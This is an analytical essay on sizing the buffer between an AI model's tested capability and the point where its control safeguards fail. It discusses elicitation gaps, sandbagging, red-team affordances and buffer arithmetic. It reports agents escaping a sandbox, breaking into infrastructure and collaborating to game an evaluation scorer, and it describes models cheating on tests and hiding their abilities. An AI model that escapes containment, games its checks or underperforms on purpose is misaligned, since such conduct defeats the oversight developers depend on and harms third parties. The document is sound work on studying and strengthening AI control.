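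A further weakness, which he lists himself in a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. Researchers usually describe progress with a curve of the form

*L* = *E* + *a* / *C*^*b*

where *C* is effective compute, *E* is the floor, and *a* and *b* are constants. Take 0.15 as an illustrative value for *b* and consider a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.50, the reducible part of the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.20, which takes about 15 times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.65, the reducible part falls from 0.15 to 0.05, which takes about 1,500 times. The same small step in loss could therefore be a modest advance or an enormous one, and a buffer stated in loss would inherit that uncertainty.

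Kaplan's main objection concerns *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. This stage can greatly raise a model's ability without changing the pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures he compared, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
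|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A common limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was far more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The effect is even larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A testing schedule based only on pretraining loss might have triggered almost no new tests in those years. Part of the flat stretch may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its held-out dataset is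 small. The researcher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the curve's shape reflects measurement problems. But the differences between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are too large for such problems to explain.

Pretraining has since become important again. OpenAI says its loss curve accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in compute and only partly because of automation. Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. If that happened, algorithms would account for much more of the yearly growth. If compute still tripled each year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to produce the 81x rate.

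Kaplan also worries that under a limit on loss alone, developers could game the measure and might shift their effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other unwanted ways. He would rather combine tests of finished models, such as the Epoch index, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

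The two proposals partly overlap, since Pachocki also asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". A developer could use a fall in loss to trigger an early round of testing during pretraining, then test the finished model to decide whether it has reached a threshold. Raw training compute would be a poor substitute for either measure. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less.

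### Putting a number on post-training gains

Well before this debate, Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to express post-training enhancements in units of compute. Their 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, ran no new experiments but reviewed published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing the best of several answers, and training on generated data.

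For each enhancement, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called this the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test without a web browser and 55% with one. If a model trained with eight times the compute scores 55% without the browser, the browser's compute-equivalent gain on that test is a factor of eight.

Most of the surveyed enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic's buffer that year was a factor of six, so a single fivefold enhancement would have reduced it to a factor of 1.2, even if the model had not otherwise improved.

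These numbers cannot be used directly to set a buffer, because each measures one enhancement on one test. A browser may give an eightfold gain on factual questions and none on arithmetic. The gains from two enhancements that fix the same weakness will not multiply. Anthropic cited this study in its May 2025 policy but still counted such gains in months. The study measured existing techniques, but a developer setting a buffer needs to know the combined effect of techniques that people will invent before the next test.

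The figures Kaplan compared allow a rough update. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining than GPT-4o, scored 10 index points higher. o3, whose pretraining was nearly the same as GPT-4o's, scored 22 points higher. Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-4.5's better pretraining was worth a fourfold rise in effective compute, and that each further fourfold rise adds another 10 points. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 would then be worth 4^1.55, or about 9 times the compute, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would be worth 4^2.2, or about 21 times. If the better pretraining was worth more than a fourfold rise, both estimates are too low.

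On these assumptions, the reasoning models gained as much as the largest enhancements in the 2023 survey, and across a broad index instead of one test. The 10 points that Anthropic added between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet would equal another fourfold rise, a whole 2023 testing interval, with almost no change in pretraining loss. A buffer that covers only growth in pretraining is therefore much too small. It is harder to say how much to add for later training, because those gains have come in bursts when someone found a new method.

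### The elicitation gap

Testers who ask a question once, in plain words, measure only what the model does by default. A determined user will try other phrasings, supply tools, break the task into steps and retry after failures.

Retries alone can change the result completely. If a model completes a task in 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

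1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

A tester who allows one attempt would report a 20% success rate, but someone who can make ten attempts and recognise one that worked would succeed 89% of the time.

To close the gap, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing versions of the model without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, because a model that refuses to answer may appear unable to. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as rarely as possible. They also had to consider scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting, and check that a poor result reflected the model's limits rather than a fault in the test, such as a broken tool or an unclear instruction.

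Testers can judge their progress by whether extra effort still raises the score. If a week of work on prompts and tools takes a model from 30% to 45%, and a second week takes it to 58%, they are clearly still underestimating the model. If the second week adds only one point, they have probably reached the limit of the methods they know, but the model could still do far better with methods nobody has discovered. GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, but developers took years more to turn that ability into models like o3. If Pachocki is right that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining produced, then much of o3's advantage was already latent in models of GPT-4o's generation, and no tester at the time could have shown it.

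The elicitation gap therefore has two parts. The first is the difference between the testers' methods and the best current ones, which testers can narrow with more time and money. The second is the improvement in methods before the next test, which they can only forecast. Anthropic, which required such forecasts in 2025, called them an open research question.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability when it appears to do a task that it has not done. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differed because of how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by getting a passing result without doing the task as intended. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

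The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. In working time, they range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. If a developer believes that danger begins at 40-hour tasks, the lowest estimate implies that the model's time horizon would have to grow 3.5-fold to reach that point, while the other two imply that the model has already passed it.

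None of the ways of scoring these attempts is obviously correct. Testers who count cheating as failure may underrate a model that could also have done the task honestly, while those who count it as success credit the model with a skill it hasn't shown. The cheating also matters to a developer relying on a control protocol, because a model that finds unintended ways to pass a test may be better at finding unintended ways around a safeguard. A developer would do well to report all the estimates, as METR did, and base its buffer on the one that puts the model closest to the point where control measures fail.

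### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test might hold back some of its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Either would make the distance to the breaking point look larger than it is. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could always make its case against sabotage, because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". The policy also recommends that once models do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers examine whether the models could have manipulated the evidence.

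Anthropic's recent system cards include an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores improve as the pretrained models get larger, but Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of evaluations makes this trend harder to interpret. The larger models may behave better, or they may more often recognise that they are being tested, and the scores do not separate the two. The scores measure behaviour rather than capability, but capability tests have the same problem if a model has any reason to look weak. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of both evaluation and training as pretraining improves.

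Deliberate underperformance differs from an ordinary elicitation gap because better prompts may not reduce it. Fine-tuning on the task is a stronger remedy because it directly rewards the model for succeeding, but it requires good examples of success, which testers may not have for the hardest and most dangerous tasks. Testers can also read a model's chain of thought for signs that it has recognised the test, though Kaplan concedes that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

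Pretraining loss does not depend on the model's cooperation the way test scores do, because pretraining pushes the model towards better predictions at every step. If the loss has fallen sharply but scores on dangerous tasks have not moved, testers have reason to suspect their elicitation before they conclude that the model is weak. This comparison does not help detect gains from reinforcement learning, which can leave the loss unchanged. For those gains, the most relevant item on Kaplan's list is the direct test of whether a model can evade monitoring, because it measures the model against the safeguards meant to contain it.

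## Finding the breaking point by testing against a stronger adversary

A developer that tests whether its current model can evade the safeguards learns whether they hold at today's level of capability. To set a buffer, it also needs to know how much the model could improve before they failed, but it has no stronger model to test them with. It can instead strengthen the adversary by giving its red team advantages that the model will not have in service. Engineers sometimes do something similar when they load a new bridge with more than its rated weight, so that ordinary traffic stays below a load the bridge has already carried. If the safeguards hold against the strengthened red team, they probably have some margin against a more capable model that lacks those advantages.

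### What the red team gets

The extra help given to a red team can include information, time, tools, human experts, and removal of the model's own refusals. Most of these substitute for something a stronger model might manage by itself. For example, a red team that is told about the safeguards can skip discoveries that a stronger model might make, and human experts can provide judgement that the present model lacks. Removing refusals doesn't make the model more skilled, but it makes the model attempt the attack, which control arguments already assume it will do.

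Developers already give outside testers some of these advantages. When AISI red-teamed the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave it in-depth access to its systems and did custom work to support the tests. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive unfinished versions of models, source code and access to monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible for the work. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect it.

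Anthropic wants its own red team to become better at finding ways around its deployment safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The company could check this by giving both groups the same safeguards to attack and the same number of weeks. Meeting this target would give it a lead over human attackers, but it would still not know how much more capable a model could become before that lead was gone.

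Tests of safeguards and tests of ability are easy to confuse because both may use a model with its refusals removed. In an ability test, the developer switches the safeguards off to learn what the model can do, which gives a value for *M*. In a safeguards test, the developer leaves the monitoring, restrictions and human review running as they would in service while a red team tries to get past them, which helps estimate the breaking point, *B*. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required separate assessments of the model's capability and of whether the safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

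A developer needs both the ability test and the safeguards test. If it runs only the ability test, it may learn that a model can sabotage code when nobody is watching, but not whether the monitor would catch it. If it runs only the safeguards test and the safeguards hold, it cannot tell whether they are good or the model is weak. Testing with a weak model would give the developer a false impression of *B*, and the next model might get past the safeguards immediately.

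### Turning an advantage into a buffer

A developer has to express an extra affordance in effective compute to count it as part of a buffer. In a hypothetical example, a company runs the same safeguards test against three adversaries.

| Adversary | Tests in which the safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| Present model | 2% |
| Present model with the extra affordance | 10% |
| Model with 10x the effective compute, no extra affordance | 10% |

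The affordance raises the failure rate by as much as a tenfold rise in effective compute does, so for this test it is worth about 10x. More generally, let *f*(*C*, *a*) be the failure rate against a model with effective compute *C* and affordance *a*. The affordance is worth the factor *W* that satisfies

*f*(*C*, *a*) = *f*(*W* × *C*, none)

If the company can tolerate failure in at most 10% of these tests, the breaking point lies at ten times the present model's effective compute. The company can then set its threshold at a 10% success rate on the harder test, where the model has the affordance, and act as soon as a model reaches it. A model without the affordance would still need ten times the effective compute to succeed that often, so the buffer *B*/*T* is tenfold. If the company tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, a buffer of 10/4, or 2.5 times, remains in the worst case.

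The last row of the table is the difficult one because the company does not yet have a model with ten times the compute, but it does have old models. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a model about a year old has a tenth of the present model's effective compute. The company can run both models against the same safeguards, giving the affordance only to the old one. If the failure rates match, the affordance had the same effect as a tenfold increase in effective compute for the last generation. The company then has to assume that the affordance will have about as much effect for the next generation, which it can check when the next model arrives.

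Failure rates will rarely match so neatly, and to interpolate between them the company needs a curve. A common choice is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β × ln *C*

where *p* is the failure rate. The two rates measured without the affordance, 2% and 10%, give a β of about 0.74. On this curve, an affordance that raised the failure rate only to 5% would be worth about 3.6x.

The estimate also depends on the number of tests. If the 10% with the affordance came from 10 failures in 100 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The affordance would then be worth between 3.6x and 25x, even if the other two rates were exact. At the lower end, the buffer would be smaller than a fourfold testing interval, so a model could pass one test and be beyond the breaking point by the next.

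Extra time can help an adversary as much as extra information by allowing more attempts. As with retries in an ability test, five independent attempts raise a 2% chance of success to almost 10%, provided that a failed attempt has no consequences for the adversary. In the example, four more attempts help almost as much as ten times the compute. A developer can remove most of that advantage by ending the model's access after the first attempt the developer catches, and its tests should count only the attempts that the real protocol would allow.

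The failure rates are useful mainly for comparison with each other. OpenAI cautions, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, that the results of adversarial tests depend on the testers' methods, access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. A 2% failure rate in the test therefore does not imply a 2% chance of sabotage in deployment. If the company hires a better red team halfway through, the new team may raise the failure rate by more than the affordance does, and the company would have to rerun every row.

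A more serious problem arises if the stronger model would get past the safeguards by a different route from the assisted model. Suppose the affordance is information about gaps in what the monitor checks, and the present model succeeds by exploiting them. The model with ten times the compute lacks this information but happens to succeed just as often, because the monitor can't follow its more sophisticated code. If the company then closes the gaps, the assisted model's success rate drops back to 2%, and the company concludes that its buffer is much wider than tenfold. But the stronger model still gets through 10% of the time, so the buffer has not grown.

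A developer can test whether an old model with help is a fair substitute for a newer model without it. The developer can compare how the two models got past the safeguards, and check whether repairing them lowers the safeguards' failure rate against both models by a similar amount. If it does, the equivalence has some support, but only for that kind of harm and that set of safeguards. An affordance worth 10x in a test of code sabotage may be worth nothing in a test of whether a model can copy itself off the company's computers.

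### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI found the breaking point of one of its containment systems by accident, after its models had passed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's code can reach. Because the evaluations were meant to measure ability, OpenAI had not turned on all the safeguards that protect its public products. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

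OpenAI brought in METR and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get passing marks on tasks they could not solve.

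Many of those tasks may have had no solution. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. To find the limit of a model's ability, testers must set tasks beyond it, and a persistent model that cannot finish its task may start looking for other ways to score. The hardest ability tests therefore also put heavy strain on containment, and OpenAI ran these with fewer of its other safeguards.

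OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. An unreleased research model led the attack. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released that same month, but it differed in its persistence. OpenAI also says the agents that drove the incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. A developer that tracked only training compute could easily have concluded that this model was no closer to the breaking point than the one it was about to release.

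There had been earlier evidence that the containment no longer worked. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission during training. An internal team noticed such access in late May, along with messages between agents, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Staff fixed the problems they knew of, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. *M* was above *B* for those 54 days, and the company had some of the evidence but had not reached that conclusion.

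OpenAI argues that its other safeguards would have helped. In an evaluation it built afterwards, adding the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products could reduce models' propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The monitoring result suggests that the full set of safeguards has a higher breaking point than the sandbox alone. But OpenAI obtained this result by testing its monitors on an attack it had already studied in detail, and METR's agreement with the company excluded safeguard effectiveness from the investigation. The hundredfold reduction cannot count towards a control buffer, because it measures how often a model attempts an attack, and a control argument starts from the assumption that the model will attempt one.

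### Many copies acting together

METR found that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks in order to run experiments for the group. Without further experiments, however, METR could not be sure how difficult the milestones were. The agents never found the general method they were seeking for fooling the scorer, and some of the coordination may have distracted them more than it helped. METR also had only six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Still, OpenAI similarly concluded that pooling work let the agents achieve well beyond what any one of them might have alone.

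A simple calculation shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose each agent working alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a safeguard. With 700 agents that do not communicate, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ = 0.50

A developer might test single agents a few hundred times and see no failures, even though the safeguard would have about an even chance of failing once deployed.

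Communication has a larger effect when a breach takes several steps. Let there be three steps, and give each agent a 1% chance of working out any one of them. A lone agent completes all three with a probability of one in a million. Among 700 agents that do not communicate, the chance that any of them completes all three is about 0.07%. If they share what they find, the group needs only one success at each step, and the probability becomes

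(1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³ = 0.997

The individual agents are equally capable in both cases. Real agents fall short of this because they make correlated mistakes and get in each other's way, as the agents in July sometimes did. But the gap between 0.07% and 99.7% is so wide that even poor cooperation could matter a great deal.

The breaking point of a control protocol therefore depends on how many copies of the model it has to contain and whether they can communicate. A company that doubles the number of agents in its codebase may lower *B* without changing the model or the monitor. It can treat copies like any other affordance by running the safeguards test with one agent, then with ten and a hundred that are free to cooperate, and comparing the failure rates with those of a more capable agent working alone. The red team needs at least as many cooperating copies as the company expects to run, and more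 if it wants a margin. Allowing communication in the test makes sense even where the developer has forbidden it in deployment, since OpenAI had also meant to keep most of its agents apart.

### Testing containment continuously

In August, with some of its training still paused, OpenAI said it was investing in automation so that its own models could continuously test the boundaries of its sandboxes and networks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes teams of its strongest models that continuously red-team its containment as part of its safety practice. The company also says it does not rely on sandboxing alone.

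The main advantage of continuous red teaming is speed. Any new permission or piece of software can lower the breaking point, so a company that tests once a quarter could operate for weeks with a lower breaking point than it last measured. A continuous red team may find the weakness within days. Because OpenAI uses teams of models, it can also look for failures that appear only when agents cooperate.

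How much buffer this provides depends on which model the company wants to contain. If a deployed model has a quarter of the effective compute of the strongest one, and the strongest one cannot escape, the company has evidence of at least a fourfold margin. For the strongest model itself, the same result shows only that *B* is above *M*, possibly by only 1%. To learn more, the company has to give the attacking team extra affordances and estimate how much capability they add.

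A containment test also creates some of the danger it is meant to reduce. The July incident began with strong models attacking software under reduced safeguards, as their tasks required, and a containment test has similar models attack the containment itself. The test therefore needs a second barrier that the models are not asked to attack. The attacking model might also deliberately underperform, in which case developers would conclude that the safeguards worked when no capable adversary had seriously tried to break them.

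OpenAI has also trained a specialist attacker. It learned by repeatedly attacking other models while they learned to defend themselves, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026). Its developers say it has discovered kinds of attack they had not seen before. They hope that already having a system for finding new attacks will keep their testing ahead as models improve. Specialist training of this kind can give a red team a lead over a general-purpose model with the same effective compute.

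OpenAI built GPT-Red mostly to test whether outsiders can turn a model against the people using it. The company trained GPT-5.6 against it and called the result its most robust release yet. In the same month, GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face. A model can be hard to manipulate and still be good at escaping a sandbox. A developer therefore has to choose an adversary that tests for the failure it is worried about, because a wide margin against one adversary is almost no evidence of a margin against another.

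### Abilities nobody can imitate

The main objection to this approach is that no red team can imitate an ability that nobody yet has. Engineers can test a bridge with extra trucks because these are the same kind of load as ordinary trucks, and engineers know how steel responds to weight. A more capable model may strain its safeguards in a different way, as a strong wind would strain a bridge tested only with trucks. Helpers and tools can bring a model up to the level of the best human experts or somewhat beyond, but they can't show what a model would do with an insight that no expert has had.

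In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it would like structured safety arguments before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it accepts that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that did not exist at the level below.

One reply is that some limits on access hold however skilled the model is. A model cannot send a file over a network that does not exist, or read a password that isn't stored anywhere it can access. For harms that require such access, the breaking point depends on whether the limit is real, so the developer doesn't have to forecast the model's abilities. OpenAI says in its November account that it trains models without live internet access, which is a limit of this kind if nothing in the environment can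 restore the connection.

The events in July show how much depends on that condition. OpenAI had disabled internet access for many of those agents too, but software enforced the restriction, and the agents found flaws in the software. A sufficiently skilled model may get past any limit enforced this way. An unplugged network cable is a better barrier, provided that the model can't reach another machine that has a connection.

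Access limits also cannot prevent harm through the work the developer wants the model to do. A coding agent has to write code that somebody will run, and a research assistant has to give advice that somebody may follow. The developer could remove these risks only by giving up the model's benefits. It still has to know whether its monitors and reviewers can recognise harmful work from a model more capable than any they have seen, so the objection applies in full to these risks.

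A red team cannot use an ability that nobody has, but developers can grant it the *result* of one. They can assume that a future model has defeated a particular barrier, without knowing how, and test whether the remaining safeguards would contain the damage. OpenAI now designs its network isolation on a similar principle, so that one compromised component should not by itself open a way to the internet. If it had run such a test before July, with the sandbox barrier already down, it could have learned how long its staff would take to notice. The method works only for barriers that the developer knows it relies on, so it would not cover a model that found a form of influence nobody had considered.

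On balance, the objection defeats any claim that a red team can establish a safe distance from all future models. It is much weaker against a claim about the next model, if that model is a few times more capable and resembles the present one in kind. Publishing forecasts of the failure rate against each new model would help here too. If the forecasts are repeatedly close, a tested advantage of 10x deserves some weight in setting the buffer. If new models keep getting through by routes that the assisted red team never used, the developer should give the 10x little weight and put more effort into limiting access.

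## Working out how large the buffer must be

A tenfold buffer between a model's tested capability and the point where control measures fail is enough only if capability growth and measurement error have a combined effect of no more than a factor of ten before stronger safeguards are in place.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expects companies to quantify their safety margin, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A company can do this by estimating each of these effects separately and combining the results.

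### The formula

Each effect is a ratio of effective compute, so they multiply:

*B*/*T* ≥ *k* × *D* × *R* × *H* × *U*

As before, *k* is the growth a developer allows between tests. *D* is the growth while a test runs, *R* the growth until stronger safeguards are working, *H* the elicitation gap, and *U* an allowance for errors in the estimates of *M* and *B*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

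ln(*B*/*T*) ≥ ln *k* + ln *D* + ln *R* + ln *H* + ln *U*

If growth is steady, each logarithm is proportional to a length of time, so a developer can also convert each term to months and add them up. The table does this for an invented company, assuming an illustrative growth rate of 9x a year.

| Term | Assumption | Factor | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*, growth until the next test | Tests at every fourfold rise | 4 | 7.6 |
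| *D*, growth while the test runs | One month | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| *R*, growth until safeguards are stronger | Two months | 1.44 | 2.0 |
| *H*, elicitation gap | Fivefold | 5 | 8.8 |
| *U*, error in *M* and *B* | Each uncertain by a factor of 2 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Whole buffer | | about 170 | 28 |

The first three terms alone multiply to 4 × 1.20 × 1.44, or 6.9, which exceeds Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023 even if every measurement is perfect. However, Anthropic had promised to pause training in time, so it did not plan to let all of this growth happen. Two months is not a pessimistic estimate of the response time, since 54 days passed in the Hugging Face incident before OpenAI began its investigation. At 9x a year, growth over those 54 days would be a factor of 1.4.

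The elicitation gap raises the total from 6.9 to about 35. A fivefold gap is roughly the gain from one good post-training enhancement in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. A company that has already included future enhancements in its growth rate should use a smaller *H* to avoid counting them twice.

### Errors in the two measurements

Suppose that the estimates of *M* and *B* could each be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and that this is one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution on that scale, the uncertainty in the distance between *M* and *B* is

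σ = √(σ_M² + σ_B²) = √(0.69² + 0.69²) = 0.98

To be 95% confident that the errors will not use up more than their share of the buffer, the company needs 1.645 standard deviations:

*U* = *e*^(1.645 × 0.98) = 5.0

This brings the total to about 170, or more than two years of progress.

The chance of a catastrophe is lower than the remaining 5%, because the safeguards would fail only if the other terms were also near their assumed values, and harm would follow only if the model attempted something. But a company might want the buffer by itself to hold with 99.9% confidence, in line with the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example. It would then need a *U* of about 21 and a total buffer of about 720, which is three years of progress. These figures also depend on how often errors far out in the tail of the distribution occur, and nobody has any evidence about that.

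The assumption of independence can be wrong in either direction. With a correlation ρ between the two errors, the formula becomes

σ = √(σ_M² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Mσ_B)

If a single mistake in converting test results into effective compute makes the company overstate both *M* and *B*, much of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5, *U* falls to 3.1 and the whole buffer to about 110. If a model underperforms in every test, the company understates *M* and overstates *B*, so the errors compound. With a correlation of −0.5, *U* rises to 7.2 and the buffer to about 250. If the two errors always move in opposite directions by the same factor, the buffer must be about 340.

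The unfavourable case seems more likely in practice, because the same staff often run both tests with the same model and elicitation methods. A company can reduce the problem by having separate teams estimate *M* and *B* with different methods.

### Which terms a company can shrink

The company can reduce the required buffer by changing its practices. Each row of the next table adds one change to those above it.

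| Change | Required buffer | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170x | 28 |
| Training stops once a test shows that the model has reached *T* | 120x | 26 |
| Training also pauses during every test | 100x | 25 |
| Tests come at every doubling | 50x | 21 |
| Each measurement is good to a factor of 1.5 | 26x | 18 |
| The elicitation gap is 2.5x | 13x | 14 |

Stopping at the trigger removes *R* but leaves *D*, because the company does not know that the model has reached the threshold until the test is over. To remove *D*, it has to pause for every test, including those that show the model is still below the threshold. A one-month pause at every fourfold rise would take up about 12% of the time, and one at every doubling about 21%.

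Even if the company tested continuously and stopped instantly, it would still need a 25x buffer to cover the elicitation gap and measurement error. Those two terms make up more than 60% of the original buffer on the logarithmic scale, so in this case better measurement would shrink the buffer more than faster reaction would.

If progress is twice as fast as assumed, as METR's estimate suggests it might be, the growth during testing and response rises from 1.7x to 3x. The original buffer would then have to be about 300x, and the model would cross it in 16 months instead of 28.

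### How engineers set margins

Aircraft designers use a far smaller margin. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a safety factor of 1.5 for large aircraft, applied to the greatest load designers expect in service (the limit load). The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, gives the same figure for rotorcraft.

The same factor gives very different protection depending on how well people know the load and the strength. Engineers can study this by treating both as distributions and calculating the chance that the load exceeds the strength. If both are normal on a logarithmic scale, and *F* is the ratio of typical strength to typical load,

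P(failure) = Φ(−ln *F* / √(σ_load² + σ_strength²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For a control protocol, the model's capability is the load and the breaking point is the strength. Take a factor of 1.5 and suppose that load and strength are each uncertain by about 10%. The chance of failure is then about 0.2%. If each is uncertain by a factor of 2, as in the example above, it is 34%.

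The code allows aircraft designers a small margin only if they validate their load calculations with measurements in flight or have shown that their methods are reliable. eCFR rules for smaller aeroplanes require an additional "special factor" where a critical design value is uncertain, a part may deteriorate in service, or manufacturing and inspection leave appreciable variability. A control protocol would probably need one too, because its breaking point is uncertain.

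Designers apply only the highest relevant special factor rather than multiplying them all together. A company has to count all the growth in a model's capability before, during and after a test, because the growth in each period builds on the last. But if it has three explanations for the same disappointing test score, it should not give each its own factor.

Multiplying worst cases also makes the buffer larger than the stated confidence requires. The 170x total assumes that the model was just below the threshold at the last test and has grown by the full fourfold since. If the model is equally likely to cross at any point in the interval on a logarithmic scale, typical growth past the threshold is twofold. Treating that growth as one more uncertain quantity reduces the 95% buffer to roughly 100x. Building codes have a similar problem, because their simplifications often err on the safe side.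 *Structural design code of the 21th century*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes a project to reveal this "hidden safety" and find the best trade-off between safety and the cost of materials.

Both the fixed factor and the probabilistic method depend on evidence about failure. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, attributes the success of risk limits in aviation to empirical data and well-understood ways of failing. It points out that AI has no comparable history and may fail in new ways. Engineers who break a metal sample in a laboratory also learn about the next sample of the same alloy. When a control protocol fails, a developer learns less about the next one, because the developer repairs the flaw and then uses the protocol with a different model.

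The contrast between civil engineering and AI is only partial. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that because most structures never collapse, engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength those structures have. Vrouwenvelder's *Reliability based structural design* notes that probabilistic methods could in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on other ideas such as robustness. AI developers do have some failure data, from red-team tests and a few incidents, but they lack data about models stronger than the ones they have.

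A margin can be justified despite this lack of data. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, argues that engineers use safe design partly to cope with hazards to which they cannot assign a meaningful probability. Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic assessment is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard safety factor rules as methods for deciding with incomplete data, not as a test of whether the decision was right.

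The inputs to the buffer calculation are guesses, so a 170x buffer can't be relied on to give exactly 95% protection. But the conclusion that measurement matters more than reaction time holds even if those guesses change by fairly large amounts, and a company can act on it.

### When the tests miss a crossing

The calculation so far assumes that a test run after the AI model crosses the threshold will detect the crossing, apart from ordinary error. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of what happens when tests miss it.

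They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. Each level has tests that detect the danger at some rate *r*, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. If the true level is *y* and the detection rate is constant, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *x* is

*F*(*x*) = *e*^(−*r*(*y* − *x*))

The estimate cannot be too high, because the model excludes false alarms. Once *y* is well above zero, the estimate is too low by 1/*r* on average.

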